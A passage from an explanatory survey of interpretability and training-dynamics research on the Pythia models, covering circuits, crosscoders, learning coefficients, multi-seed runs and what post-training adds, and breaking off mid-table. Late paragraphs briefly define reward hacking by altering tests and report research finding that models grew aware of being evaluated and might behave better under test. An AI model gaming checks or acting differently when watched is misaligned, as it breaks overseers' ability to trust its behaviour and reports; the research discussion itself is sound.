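There is more than one possible explanation for why models of different sizes learn a task after the same number of tokens. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the tasks that come up most often in the training text, and all Pythia models trained on much the same text. The models also share a learning-rate warm-up over the first 3 billion tokens, which could contribute to the common timing. The 6.9B and 12B models were an exception to the pattern, as they learned the indirect-object task more slowly than the mid-sized models.

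The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that larger models have larger circuits. The correlations between model size and circuit size were 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. With six model sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

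Tracking heads works only when researchers already know which kind of head to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find unknown features, but if researchers fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, feature 500 at step 1,000 has no fixed relation to feature 500 at step 2,000. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one shared dictionary of features for many checkpoints.

If aₜ(x) is the internal vector that checkpoint t computes for token x, the crosscoder calculates

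f(x) = σ( Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b )

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

f(x) lists how active each feature is, and all checkpoints share it. Eₜ and Dₜ are separate encoder and decoder tables for each checkpoint, b and cₜ are constants, and σ sets weak activity to zero. Training makes each reconstruction âₜ(x) as close as possible to aₜ(x) while penalizing the use of many features. The penalty grows with the length of a feature's decoder vector, so training shrinks that vector to almost nothing at checkpoints where the feature is useless. The vector's length therefore measures the feature's strength at each checkpoint.

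Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of the 160M and 6.9B models at 32 checkpoints. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random weights at step 0, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form at about step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points. Around step 1,000, the directions of most features also turned by nearly 90 degrees, and they turned only slowly after that.

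This looks like a stage boundary, which Ge and colleagues describe as a shift from learning simple word statistics to learning features. But in the later period, they found that some features grew abruptly and others gradually. If every skill came from a sudden internal event, most features should have appeared abruptly.

They also report that most features persisted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. That percentage depends on how the checkpoints are spaced, and 20 of the 32 come from before step 10,000. A feature that first passed the strength threshold at step 3,000 and lasted to the end would appear in only 19 of the 32, or 59 percent. The features above 60 percent must therefore have passed the threshold by step 2,000, which supports the idea that features form in an early burst.

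Features that peaked later in training tended to be slightly more complex. In a sample of 100 features, the correlation between peak step and complexity was 0.31, so timing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 scored each feature's complexity after reading the passages that activated it most.

The team linked features to behaviour by removing them. Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the 160M model's verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features for the phrase between noun and verb. The feature that contributed most changed during training, much as the heads filling each role had changed in the circuits studied by Tigges and colleagues.

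In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared four checkpoints of the 1B model in more detail, taken at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They chose points where accuracy on grammar questions or the model's internal vectors changed sharply. The checkpoints appear to be steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, with the token counts rounded down. Accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50 percent at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion.

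For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt verb agreement at each checkpoint, and divided by the total:

share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

One feature, which detects the letters "man", had shares of 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at the end of training. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. Early features mostly responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to whole grammatical groups. New features kept appearing between 4 billion tokens and the end, although accuracy on the task hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed these changes.

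The comparison can't show precisely when such changes happened. A feature that matters only at the last checkpoint could have formed at step 5,000 or step 140,000. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints affects their conclusions and that their feature labels are partly subjective.

### Changes in the output table

When a model starts to give a correct answer, the change may lie in its internal vectors or in its output table. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separate the two. With h as the final vector and w(v) as the table's row for token v, the change in the token's score between two checkpoints is

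Δscore = Δh · w(v) + h · Δw(v) + Δh · Δw(v)

The score alone isn't enough to tell which term is responsible. At step 1,000, for example, the 1B model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with the wrong verb form, "is". When He and colleagues combined that checkpoint's vector with the finished model's output table, "are" scored higher.

On a larger set of such sentences, the swap raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent. But accuracy fell to 56.6 percent when the team rotated the finished table to match the step-1,000 table as closely as possible, so the gain depended on how the two tables were oriented. A test on ordinary text gave stronger evidence of a lag. Using the step-1,000 table with vectors from step 256 lowered the 1B model's loss by 1.50, and a later table was still better than the model's own after alignment.

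The team also fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vector as input. In the 6.9B model at step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes that used only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so the information was present in the vectors. That doesn't mean the model used it, because the probe learned from labelled answers which direction in the vector to read.

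To find when the table itself changed, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints, a method that needs only the weights, not text. They combined six measures of change into one score and tested its peak against chance by comparing it with the peaks they got after shifting each measure in time independently. In the 160M, 1B and 6.9B models, the table changed most between step 512 and about step 1,600. The result was clear in the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and less so in the largest (p = 0.04). In OLMo 2 7B, the table changed most 1 to 3 percent of the way through the first training phase, but this peak could not be distinguished from chance (p = 0.12).

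The warm-up ends inside that window, at step 1,430, so it might have caused the reorganization. The team tested this by training four models of 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's text. Halving the warm-up did not change the step at which the median feature peaked. Raising the learning rate of the output table made the peak come earlier, from step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate to step 64 at the normal rate and step 32 at four times the normal rate. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06.

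Each condition had one run, and the output table makes up a much larger share of a 31M model than of a 1B model. Still, this is one of the few experiments that deliberately changed when a supposed stage occurs. The timing of at least some stages evidently depends on a training setting that has little effect on the finished model. The experiment also matters for early safety tests, since a model's output can understate what its internal vectors already encode. He and colleagues found this lag mainly early in training, and on several tasks the model's answers later caught up with the probe.

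### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient summarizes a whole checkpoint, or one component, in a single number, whereas heads and features each describe part of a model. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same output.

Imagine all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is at most ε higher than the checkpoint's own. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region, and for very small ε the volume is approximately

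V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m − 1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity (a positive whole number), and c is a constant. If the loss rises as the square of the distance in every direction, each of the d parameters adds ½ to λ, so λ = d/2. A parameter that can change without affecting the loss adds nothing, and a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds ¼.

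For instance, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its extra loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so only one direction matters and λ is ½ instead of 1. Making ε a hundred times smaller then shrinks the region tenfold, rather than the hundredfold it would shrink if both directions mattered.

A lower λ means that the data constrain fewer directions, and in that sense the solution is simpler. So λ could distinguish models that have the same loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one network that memorizes its training data and another that finds a general rule. Both may reach the same loss, but the rule should need fewer of the weights, and the two networks may behave very differently on new data. *Patterning* (2026) explains that Bayesian inference favors the solution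 with the lower λ when losses are equal. Pythia's training procedure is not Bayesian inference, so whether it also favors that solution is an empirical question.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer. Researchers estimate it by letting a random process generate weight settings near the checkpoint w*, favouring those with low loss and pulling the process back when it strays. The estimate is

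λ̂ = nβ · [average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*]

where nβ controls how strongly the process favours low loss.

The clearest evidence that λ marks stages comes from very small transformers trained for the purpose. Ji and colleagues cite work by Hoogland and colleagues that used changes in the coefficient to divide the training of such models into stages. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the coefficient as its main tool for tracking small models as they learn to sort lists. A version for single components has also distinguished the roles of attention heads in models with known mechanisms. In models this small, researchers can often work out independently what a component does and check the coefficient against it.

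Urdshals and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety research organization Timaeus, estimated the coefficient for Pythia models of up to 6.9B parameters. Since they didn't know the true values, they compared their estimates with how far they could compress each checkpoint before its loss rose by a set amount. One compression method was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Checkpoints with higher estimates were harder to compress, and for quantization the relation was nearly linear over much of training.

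There is a theoretical reason to expect this. The team proved that, for n independent samples from a distribution the model can represent exactly, a suitable code needs λ log n more than the ideal length, apart from smaller terms. Their experiments suggest that the estimates measure some kind of complexity in Pythia, but they don't show that a bend in the curve marks a circuit forming, because both quantities can change together over training for many reasons.

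Ji and colleagues tested that link directly in the 1B model at all 154 checkpoints, using a task in which the model must close nested brackets of several types in the right order. The fully trained model succeeds only 59.5 percent of the time. When it fails, it often opens another bracket instead. The team removed components and altered their outputs, and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers as a circuit for the task. They then compared how tightly the task constrained each component's weights with how much removing the component changed the model's predictions.

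From one checkpoint to the next, the average curvature of the loss for a component changed together with the effect of removing that component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when each component's curvature was paired with the typical removal effect across the whole model. Curvature therefore mostly reflects change in the model as a whole and is little help in locating that change. Counting constrained directions gave a measure more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the growth of the circuit's components, with a correlation of only 0.09. On natural text with brackets, the agreement between the coefficient and the removal effects in the finished model fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

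They also found that, with standard settings, the usual estimator's random process moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the area around the checkpoint. When they restrained the process enough to preserve the predictions, the result depended only on the restraint. Even with a better method, the estimate depended on a sampling setting. Over part of that setting's range, a hundredfold increase raised the count of constrained directions about sixteenfold.

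The correlation with compressibility suggests that the standard estimates contain information about complexity, even if they don't measure the local quantity in the theory. For now, the coefficient is a plausible general indicator of change in Pythia, but the evidence that it identifies stages or mechanisms is much stronger in the small models.

### Do the stages hold up?

If Pythia's training had clear stages, different measurements should place the boundaries at roughly the same steps. They don't:

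| Measurement | Models | Time of change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw movement of the output table (He and colleagues) | Pythia | Just before step 256 or 512 |
| Combined reorganization of the output table (He and colleagues) | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | Steps 512 to 1,600 |
| Turn in feature directions (Ge and colleagues) | 160M | About step 1,000 |
| Induction heads (Tigges and colleagues) | Most of 70M to 2.8B | Soon after step 950 |
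| Previous-token features (Ge and colleagues) | 6.9B | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction features (Ge and colleagues) | 6.9B | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Distribution of attention weights (*basic facts about language models during training*) | Five smallest original sizes, early release | About step 20,000 |

Several of these dates cluster around step 1,000, and that agreement between different methods is the best evidence for a real early transition. The two dates for induction differ by at least a factor of ten, but they may both be right, because one study scored how attention heads behave and the other looked for features in a single layer of a larger model. A model could develop general induction heads early and go on acquiring features for particular kinds of repetition. A statement such as "induction forms at step 1,000" is therefore incomplete without an account of how induction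 was measured.

The way researchers plot training can also create or hide stages. Pythia's early checkpoints are spaced by powers of two, so many plots use a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. Suppose an invented skill follows the formula 1 − exp(−t/1,000), where t is the step. It grows fastest at the very start and slows down steadily from then on:

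| Step | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% | 100% |

On a logarithmic axis, the curve is flat until about step 100, climbs steeply and then levels off, which looks like three stages. On a linear axis covering all 143,000 steps, it looks like a single jump at the beginning, because the skill reaches 99 percent after 3 percent of training. The formula has no jump or stage boundary. A safer test is to compare the rate of change per step, or per token, before and after the supposed boundary.

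The early cluster of dates also falls next to a gap between steps 512 and 1,000, where EleutherAI saved no checkpoints. The gap covers 488 steps and about a billion tokens, during which the learning rate nearly doubled. If a measurement has its old value at step 512 and its new one at step 1,000, the change could have taken ten steps or all 488. Induction heads, feature directions and the output table all change in or near this gap, but the public checkpoints can't show whether those changes were sudden or simultaneous.

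The choice of checkpoints can affect whether a pattern appears at all. In He and colleagues' main crosscoder for the 1B model, 24 percent of the output table's features peaked early and then decayed. When the team left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02 percent.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, is a good example of a stage claim that needs more support. The index comes from a theory of consciousness in which information suddenly becomes available to the whole brain once a stimulus is strong enough. Rahbar fits a linear probe at every layer of a model and describes how accuracy rises with depth:

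accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

A high β means accuracy rises abruptly around layer ℓ₀. Before collecting data, Rahbar predicted that β would jump when induction heads formed. In the 410M model, a break-detection algorithm placed the change earlier, at step 256, where average β rose from 39.57 to 66.02.

The paper claims this transition only for the 410M model, so it can't count as a general stage of Pythia's training. The results also did not confirm Rahbar's prediction that β would rise with model size. By the paper's formula, accuracy makes most of its rise over 4.39/β layers, or 0.11 layers before the change and 0.07 after it. Probes exist only at whole layers, so no data could distinguish these widths. If β instead refers to fractions of the model's depth, the widths are 2.7 and 1.6 layers, a measurable but modest difference.

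In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim, that the 1.4B model goes through a phase transition during training. They track how distinguishable documents are from each other at each layer, and how many directions the tokens within a document vary in. In trained models, these two quantities settle into a small region as text passes through the layers, whereas in networks with random weights they usually drift away from it. The team interprets the change from one pattern to the other during training as the transition. It is plausible that training moves a model between two regimes, since the eight trained models they compared came from five families and all ended in the same region. But the change could still be gradual, and the result for the course of training comes from one model.

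Saving more checkpoints early in training would settle some of this. At the speed of the original run, rerunning the first 1,000 steps of the 160M model would take about 7 A100-hours, and anyone could save a checkpoint every ten steps. The new weights would drift somewhat from the published ones, as they did in earlier attempts to reproduce Pythia, so the rerun would show when the changes happen in a closely related model. Repeating it with several seeds would show how much that timing varies by chance.

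## Repeating the runs with different random seeds

Pythia originally included only one run for each model size and version of the training text. A skill that appears at step 20,000 in the 160M model might have appeared at step 15,000 or 40,000 with different starting weights and another shuffle of the data, so researchers can't tell from one run whether a pattern is a regular feature of training or an accident.

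Agreement between model sizes is weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs would be, because every size trained on the same batches in the same order. If a few damaged documents landed in one batch and disturbed training, all eight models might show a kink at that step, and their matching curves would look like independent confirmations of a general pattern.

### Forty-five more runs

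In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M) to measure how much runs vary. Including the original, there are now ten runs per size. The 45 new runs use the standard Pile and the original settings, and each has 154 checkpoints, for about 7,000 in all.

Each new seed changes the starting weights and the data order together, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either. The sequences also differ between runs, because the software shuffles whole documents before cutting the text into sequences. A passage at the start of a sequence in one run may be in the middle of a sequence in another.

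The team stopped at 410M because of the compute required. At the speed of the original runs, nine more runs at each of 70M, 160M and 410M would take about 36,700 A100-hours in total. Nine more 12B runs would take about 650,000 A100-hours, more than the whole original project used.

### Similar scores, different answers

The team tested the models on eight standard benchmarks. On four of them, models of every size scored close to chance. On the other four, larger models consistently scored higher, and runs of the same size mostly had similar scores. Accuracy began to rise around step 1,000. At every size below 410M, it then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the late decline that Godey and colleagues studied in small models was not a chance result of the original runs.

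Two runs with the same score can still answer different questions correctly. The team measured agreement between each run and the original one with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it is when four options are equally popular, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers during the early peak, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

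Gender bias scores varied a lot between runs, which the team attributes to unreliable benchmarks. Whatever the cause, this variation is a reason for caution about the pronoun experiment, which had one run per condition.

The team also trained probes to predict seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, from the models' internal vectors. The probes' scores improved from about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. But each curve joins the results for all seven tasks, so two models would correlate strongly just because the same tasks are hard for both. Another measure, how far the probes' directions turned between checkpoints, had a correlation of 0.94 between sizes, but it roughly followed the learning rate, which has the same schedule in every run.

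To identify training phases, the team summarized the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size and spread. It then fitted a hidden Markov model, which represents a run as a sequence of hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and used it to infer the most likely sequence. The team used five states for every model size. The table shows the average training step at which each change of state occurred and how much that step varied between runs. It excludes two 410M runs that failed.

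| Size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

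For models with up to 160M parameters, runs of the same size changed state at nearly the same steps. This shows that their weights developed similarly, but not that training has stages. A method that must find five states will divide even a smooth curve into five, and will divide similar curves in similar places.

### Two failed runs at 410M

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model are the only outliers among the fifty runs. Their loss spiked during training and their performance dropped suddenly. The team identified them by their final accuracy, which was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These two runs also entered one state too early, skipped the next and later fell back to earlier ones, whereas the stable runs passed through the states in order.

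The same two runs also stand out on other measures. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the final predictions of these two runs differ much more from those of the other 410M runs than the other runs' predictions differ from each other.

With only ten runs, the two-standard-deviation rule can miss bad runs, because they also widen the spread. If three of the ten had failed equally badly, each would have been only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rule would have flagged none of them.

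The team also tried to predict a run's final performance from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. At 410M, these counts explained 99 percent of the variation between runs, but that figure rests on little evidence. The five counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary freely, and four random predictors fitted to ten runs would explain 44 percent of the variation on average. Most of the variation also seems to come from seed 4. In the paper's figures for individual runs, which appear to be fitted scores, seed 4 is 2.80 standard deviations below the average and seed 3 is only 0.57 below.

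A developer would want to spot such a run early enough to stop it. The failed runs' states diverged long before their scores fell, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction.

Nobody knows how common such failures are in larger Pythia models. At 410M, two of ten runs failed, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

### Runs with the wrong labels

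EleutherAI also released six 160M runs intended to separate the two effects of a seed. Three were meant to change only the data order, and the other three only the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that neither set matches its description (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

The runs that were supposed to start from new weights have new weights at step 0, but at step 1 their weights are identical to those of the original 160M model. To check that training continued from those weights, the team looked at rows of the embedding table that no token uses. The training text never affects these rows, and weight decay only shrinks them, so their direction stays the same throughout training. In the final checkpoints, the rows still pointed in the same direction as at step 1.

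These three runs therefore have the same starting weights and data order as the original. The only known difference is in the optimizer, whose first running averages apparently came from the discarded weights. This very small initial disturbance was enough to make their final weights about as different from the original's as those of the runs with a different data order. A rerun with the original seed on eight processors instead of 32 also gave a noticeably different model.

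The runs with a new data order do start from the original weights, but their order doesn't match their seed labels. Tang and colleagues found this by examining rare tokens. A token's embedding row hardly changes until the token appears in training, so the unchanged rows at an early checkpoint indicate which tokens haven't appeared yet. The sets of unchanged rows matched neither those of the original run nor those of the ordinary runs with the same seed numbers. Researchers can still use the reordered runs to study the effect of changing the order, but they shouldn't use the order files for those seeds to identify the text seen at each step.

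Studies that used the mislabelled runs have less independent evidence than they seem to. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined a temporary dip in accuracy on the indirect-object task, during which models prefer the wrong name. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in all nine extra 160M runs, with an average low of 27.7 percent, compared with 31.7 percent in the original run, so the dip is clearly not an accident of one run. But the nine include mislabelled runs that supposedly changed only the starting weights, so the test varied those weights less than the paper claims.

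### What separate runs have in common

Tang and colleagues trained new 160M models that do combine the original order with different starting weights. They used these models to study subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to prefer a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the added preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain in those cases.

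| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights helped far more than sharing a data order, so some trace of the starting weights remains at the end of training. When teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, the effect was weak early in training and then rose sharply, but the size of the rise and the step at which it happened varied between 160M runs.

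Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the runs' predictions directly. For two runs that give token v the probabilities p(v) and q(v), they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

and averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in held-out text. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike as they all learned the overall frequencies of words. They then diverged until about step 2,000, although every run was getting better at predicting text, because they differed in how they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

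By the end of training, the runs made similar predictions for frequent words and function words such as "the", but differed more on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Results about rare names or facts are therefore especially likely to depend on the seed. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of their ten pairs of 410M runs include a failed run, which probably makes the 410M model look less consistent across seeds than it is.

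Two models can make similar predictions without having similar internal parts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's axes, the individual numbers in its internal vectors, have counterparts in other models. They ran 627 sentences through two 160M models trained with different seeds. For each axis in one model, they found the most strongly correlated axis in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the test after randomly rotating one model's vectors, which mixes the axes but preserves the distances between sentences.

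The average correlation was 0.30 without rotation, higher than between the 160M model and any model from another family. Rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the average for the other pairs, which fell from 0.27 to 0.25. This suggests that separate runs share a slight preference for particular axes, but most of their agreement doesn't depend on that preference. The extra agreement from the original axes grew during training, from about 0.003 to 0.014 on average across five model sizes. De Varda and colleagues compared only one pair of runs at each size, so their result could vary with the choice of seeds.

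Attention heads are also partly consistent between runs and partly random. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed a grammatical mechanism in ten 410M runs. The models generally learned the behaviour first and concentrated it in fewer components later, except in the two failed runs, where the measure of concentration rebounded at the setbacks in training. In every run, the three most important heads changed during training, and the main head at the end was in the last third of the layers. A researcher can expect to find such a head at roughly that depth in another run, but not with the same layer and head number.

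### How uncertain one run is

The table of state changes allows a simple estimate of how far a single run can mislead. On average, the second change came at step 38,000 in the 14M model and step 42,000 in the 31M model. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the measure of stability that van der Wal and colleagues use, the difference between one run of each size has a standard deviation of

√(3,500² + 2,600²) ≈ 4,400 steps

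The average difference is only 4,000 steps. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of comparisons between one run of each size would give a difference between −4,500 and 12,500 steps, and nearly one in five would put the two sizes in the wrong order. With ten runs of each size, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1,400 steps, and the order is fairly reliable.

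Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. The same change comes 10,000 steps earlier in the 160M model than in the 70M model, and the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 3,200 steps, so a single pair of runs would show the wrong order only about once in a thousand times.

A researcher with only one run can't make this calculation, because one run gives no estimate of the spread. Using the spread from a smaller model is risky, because the spread for the second change is 800 steps at 160M and 24,100 steps at 410M, even without the failed runs.

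### Which findings the extra seeds can check

The extra runs are most useful for findings about models of up to 410M parameters, such as when grammar appears or which heads form a circuit. Each run uses a different order of the text, so a change that comes at the same step in all ten can't be due to one odd batch. It could still be due to the shared learning-rate schedule, whose warm-up ends close to several proposed stage boundaries.

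The repeated runs could also better test whether a text's position in training affects memorization, because the same passage comes early in some runs and late in others. The 410M model memorizes about 0.7 percent of its training sequences, which is enough for such a test. If each shuffle leaves a different tenth of the Pile unused, about 65 percent of documents are missing from at least one of the ten runs at each size. Comparing runs with and without a set of documents would help show how a model behaves when it hasn't trained on them, which Lesci and colleagues had to estimate.

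Researchers can't use the extra seeds to check results that appear only in larger models. These include most of the gap between common and rare numbers in multiplication, the 6.9B model's reversal in the pronoun experiment, and predictions of what the 12B model will memorize. The deduplicated models have no extra seeds either, so the evidence on the effects of the second pass through the text still comes from one run per size. Three more runs of the 1B model would take about 14,500 A100-hours at the original speed and would give a first estimate of how much results vary between seeds above 410M.

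## Questions that need larger or differently trained models

Training Pythia with more random seeds would make its results more reliable, but it wouldn't let researchers study abilities that models of this size never acquire, or behaviour that comes from training these models never had. Some questions need more compute, others need post-training, and a few need only different text or another architecture. Newer open suites provide several of these, but not all.

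### How small the largest Pythia run is

Training a dense transformer takes about six operations per parameter for every token: two to run the model forward and four to calculate the gradients. For Pythia's 12B model, that comes to

6 × 12 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, its flagship model of July 2025. That is roughly 23,000 times the training compute of Pythia's 12B model. Epoch's figure is an outside estimate, but even if it were three times too high, the ratio would still be above 7,000. Within Pythia, the 12B model took only about 860 times as much compute as the 14M model. Extrapolating from Pythia to a frontier system therefore spans a much larger increase in compute than the suite itself covers.

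Benchmark results for larger open models suggest which abilities Pythia models never acquire. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared several larger models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Apertus 70B, which has almost six times as many parameters as Pythia 12B, solved 0.3 percent of the 2024 problems after instruction tuning. OLMo 2 32B solved 4.6 percent. Pythia 12B gets most multiplication problems wrong when one of the numbers is rare in its training text, so it has no realistic chance on AIME problems, and its 154 checkpoints can't show how the ability to solve them develops. Nor can they show how models learn to write long programs or use tools over many steps.

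More parameters alone don't produce these abilities. Olmo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters, like OLMo 2 32B, but solved 80.6 percent of the same problems. Its pretraining text was different, and its developers also trained it on long written reasoning and rewarded it for correct answers. Its factual recall did not improve in the same way. It scored 30.9 on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, while OLMo 2 32B scored 37.2.

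### Training that Pythia never had

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

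EleutherAI did none of this with the Pythia models, so none of their checkpoints show a model learning to refuse requests. A pretrained model may continue a text with a refusal, because refusals occur in ordinary writing, but it hasn't been taught which requests to refuse. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as by changing the tests a program is supposed to pass. It can't arise in training that has no reward. Deception is less clear-cut, since any pretrained model can write a liar's dialogue in a story. Safety researchers worry more about a model that misleads its users or developers because doing so helped it in training, and pretraining on a fixed text offers no such advantage.

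Laboratories can study these changes on their own checkpoints. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose during an OpenAI training run. The written reasoning of later checkpoints more often included statements that the model was probably being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere. The measurement can't fully separate growing awareness from a growing habit of mentioning it, but finding the rise required examining checkpoints from before the end of training.

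Outsiders can now attempt similar measurements on Olmo 3, the newest generation of the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger and colleagues released models and data for SFT, DPO and RL, along with 7B models called RL-Zero that went straight from pretraining to RL. Because the RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning on example conversations, that step can't explain any new behaviour in them. However, their mid-training text contains instructions and reasoning, so they had seen more than ordinary prose before RL began.

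Open pretraining data also help explain what reinforcement learning does. Most earlier open research used models whose training text was secret. In some of that research, meaningless rewards raised test scores about as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this can happen if the model has already trained on the test questions, because almost any further training may then bring out the answers. For RL-Zero, they removed reinforcement-learning questions that overlapped with the earlier training text.

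Anyone can also post-train Pythia, as Tang and colleagues did for their subliminal-learning experiment, but this is unlikely to work well for reasoning. *K2-V2* (2025), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi on its 70B model, argues that tuning weak base models for reasoning yields little scientific insight. The institute had a stronger model to promote, but the argument is sound for the hardest tasks. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model solves competition problems once in a million attempts, and training allows 64 attempts per problem, it would go through more than 15,000 problems on average for each correct answer.

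### Short, English, dense and evenly mixed

Some of Pythia's limits come from how it was trained rather than its size. Its models accept at most 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 English words, but a written solution to a hard mathematics problem can take many thousands of tokens. Olmo 3 accepts about 65,000 tokens after an extra stage of training on long documents. Pythia's training text is mostly English, so it is a poor choice for studying whether a model that learns a fact in one language can recall it in another. K2-V2's training text includes Arabic and other languages.

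Pythia is also dense, meaning that it uses every parameter outside the embedding tables to process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model of this kind from the chip maker AMD that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token. In all but the first layer, the router picks 6 of 64 experts, and another two process every token. During preference training, the team switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across experts, to keep the routing from drifting. Pythia has no routing, so researchers can't use it to study how experts come to specialize or how post-training changes their roles.

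The biggest difference in recipe may be the order of the text. EleutherAI shuffled the Pile, so a Pythia model trains on roughly the same mixture throughout. Many newer developers add mid-training, a shorter stage with selected text towards the end. In Olmo 3, it takes 100 billion tokens after up to 5.9 trillion of ordinary pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on how-to procedures from the web, reports the following scores for two OLMo 2 models:

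| Point in training | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
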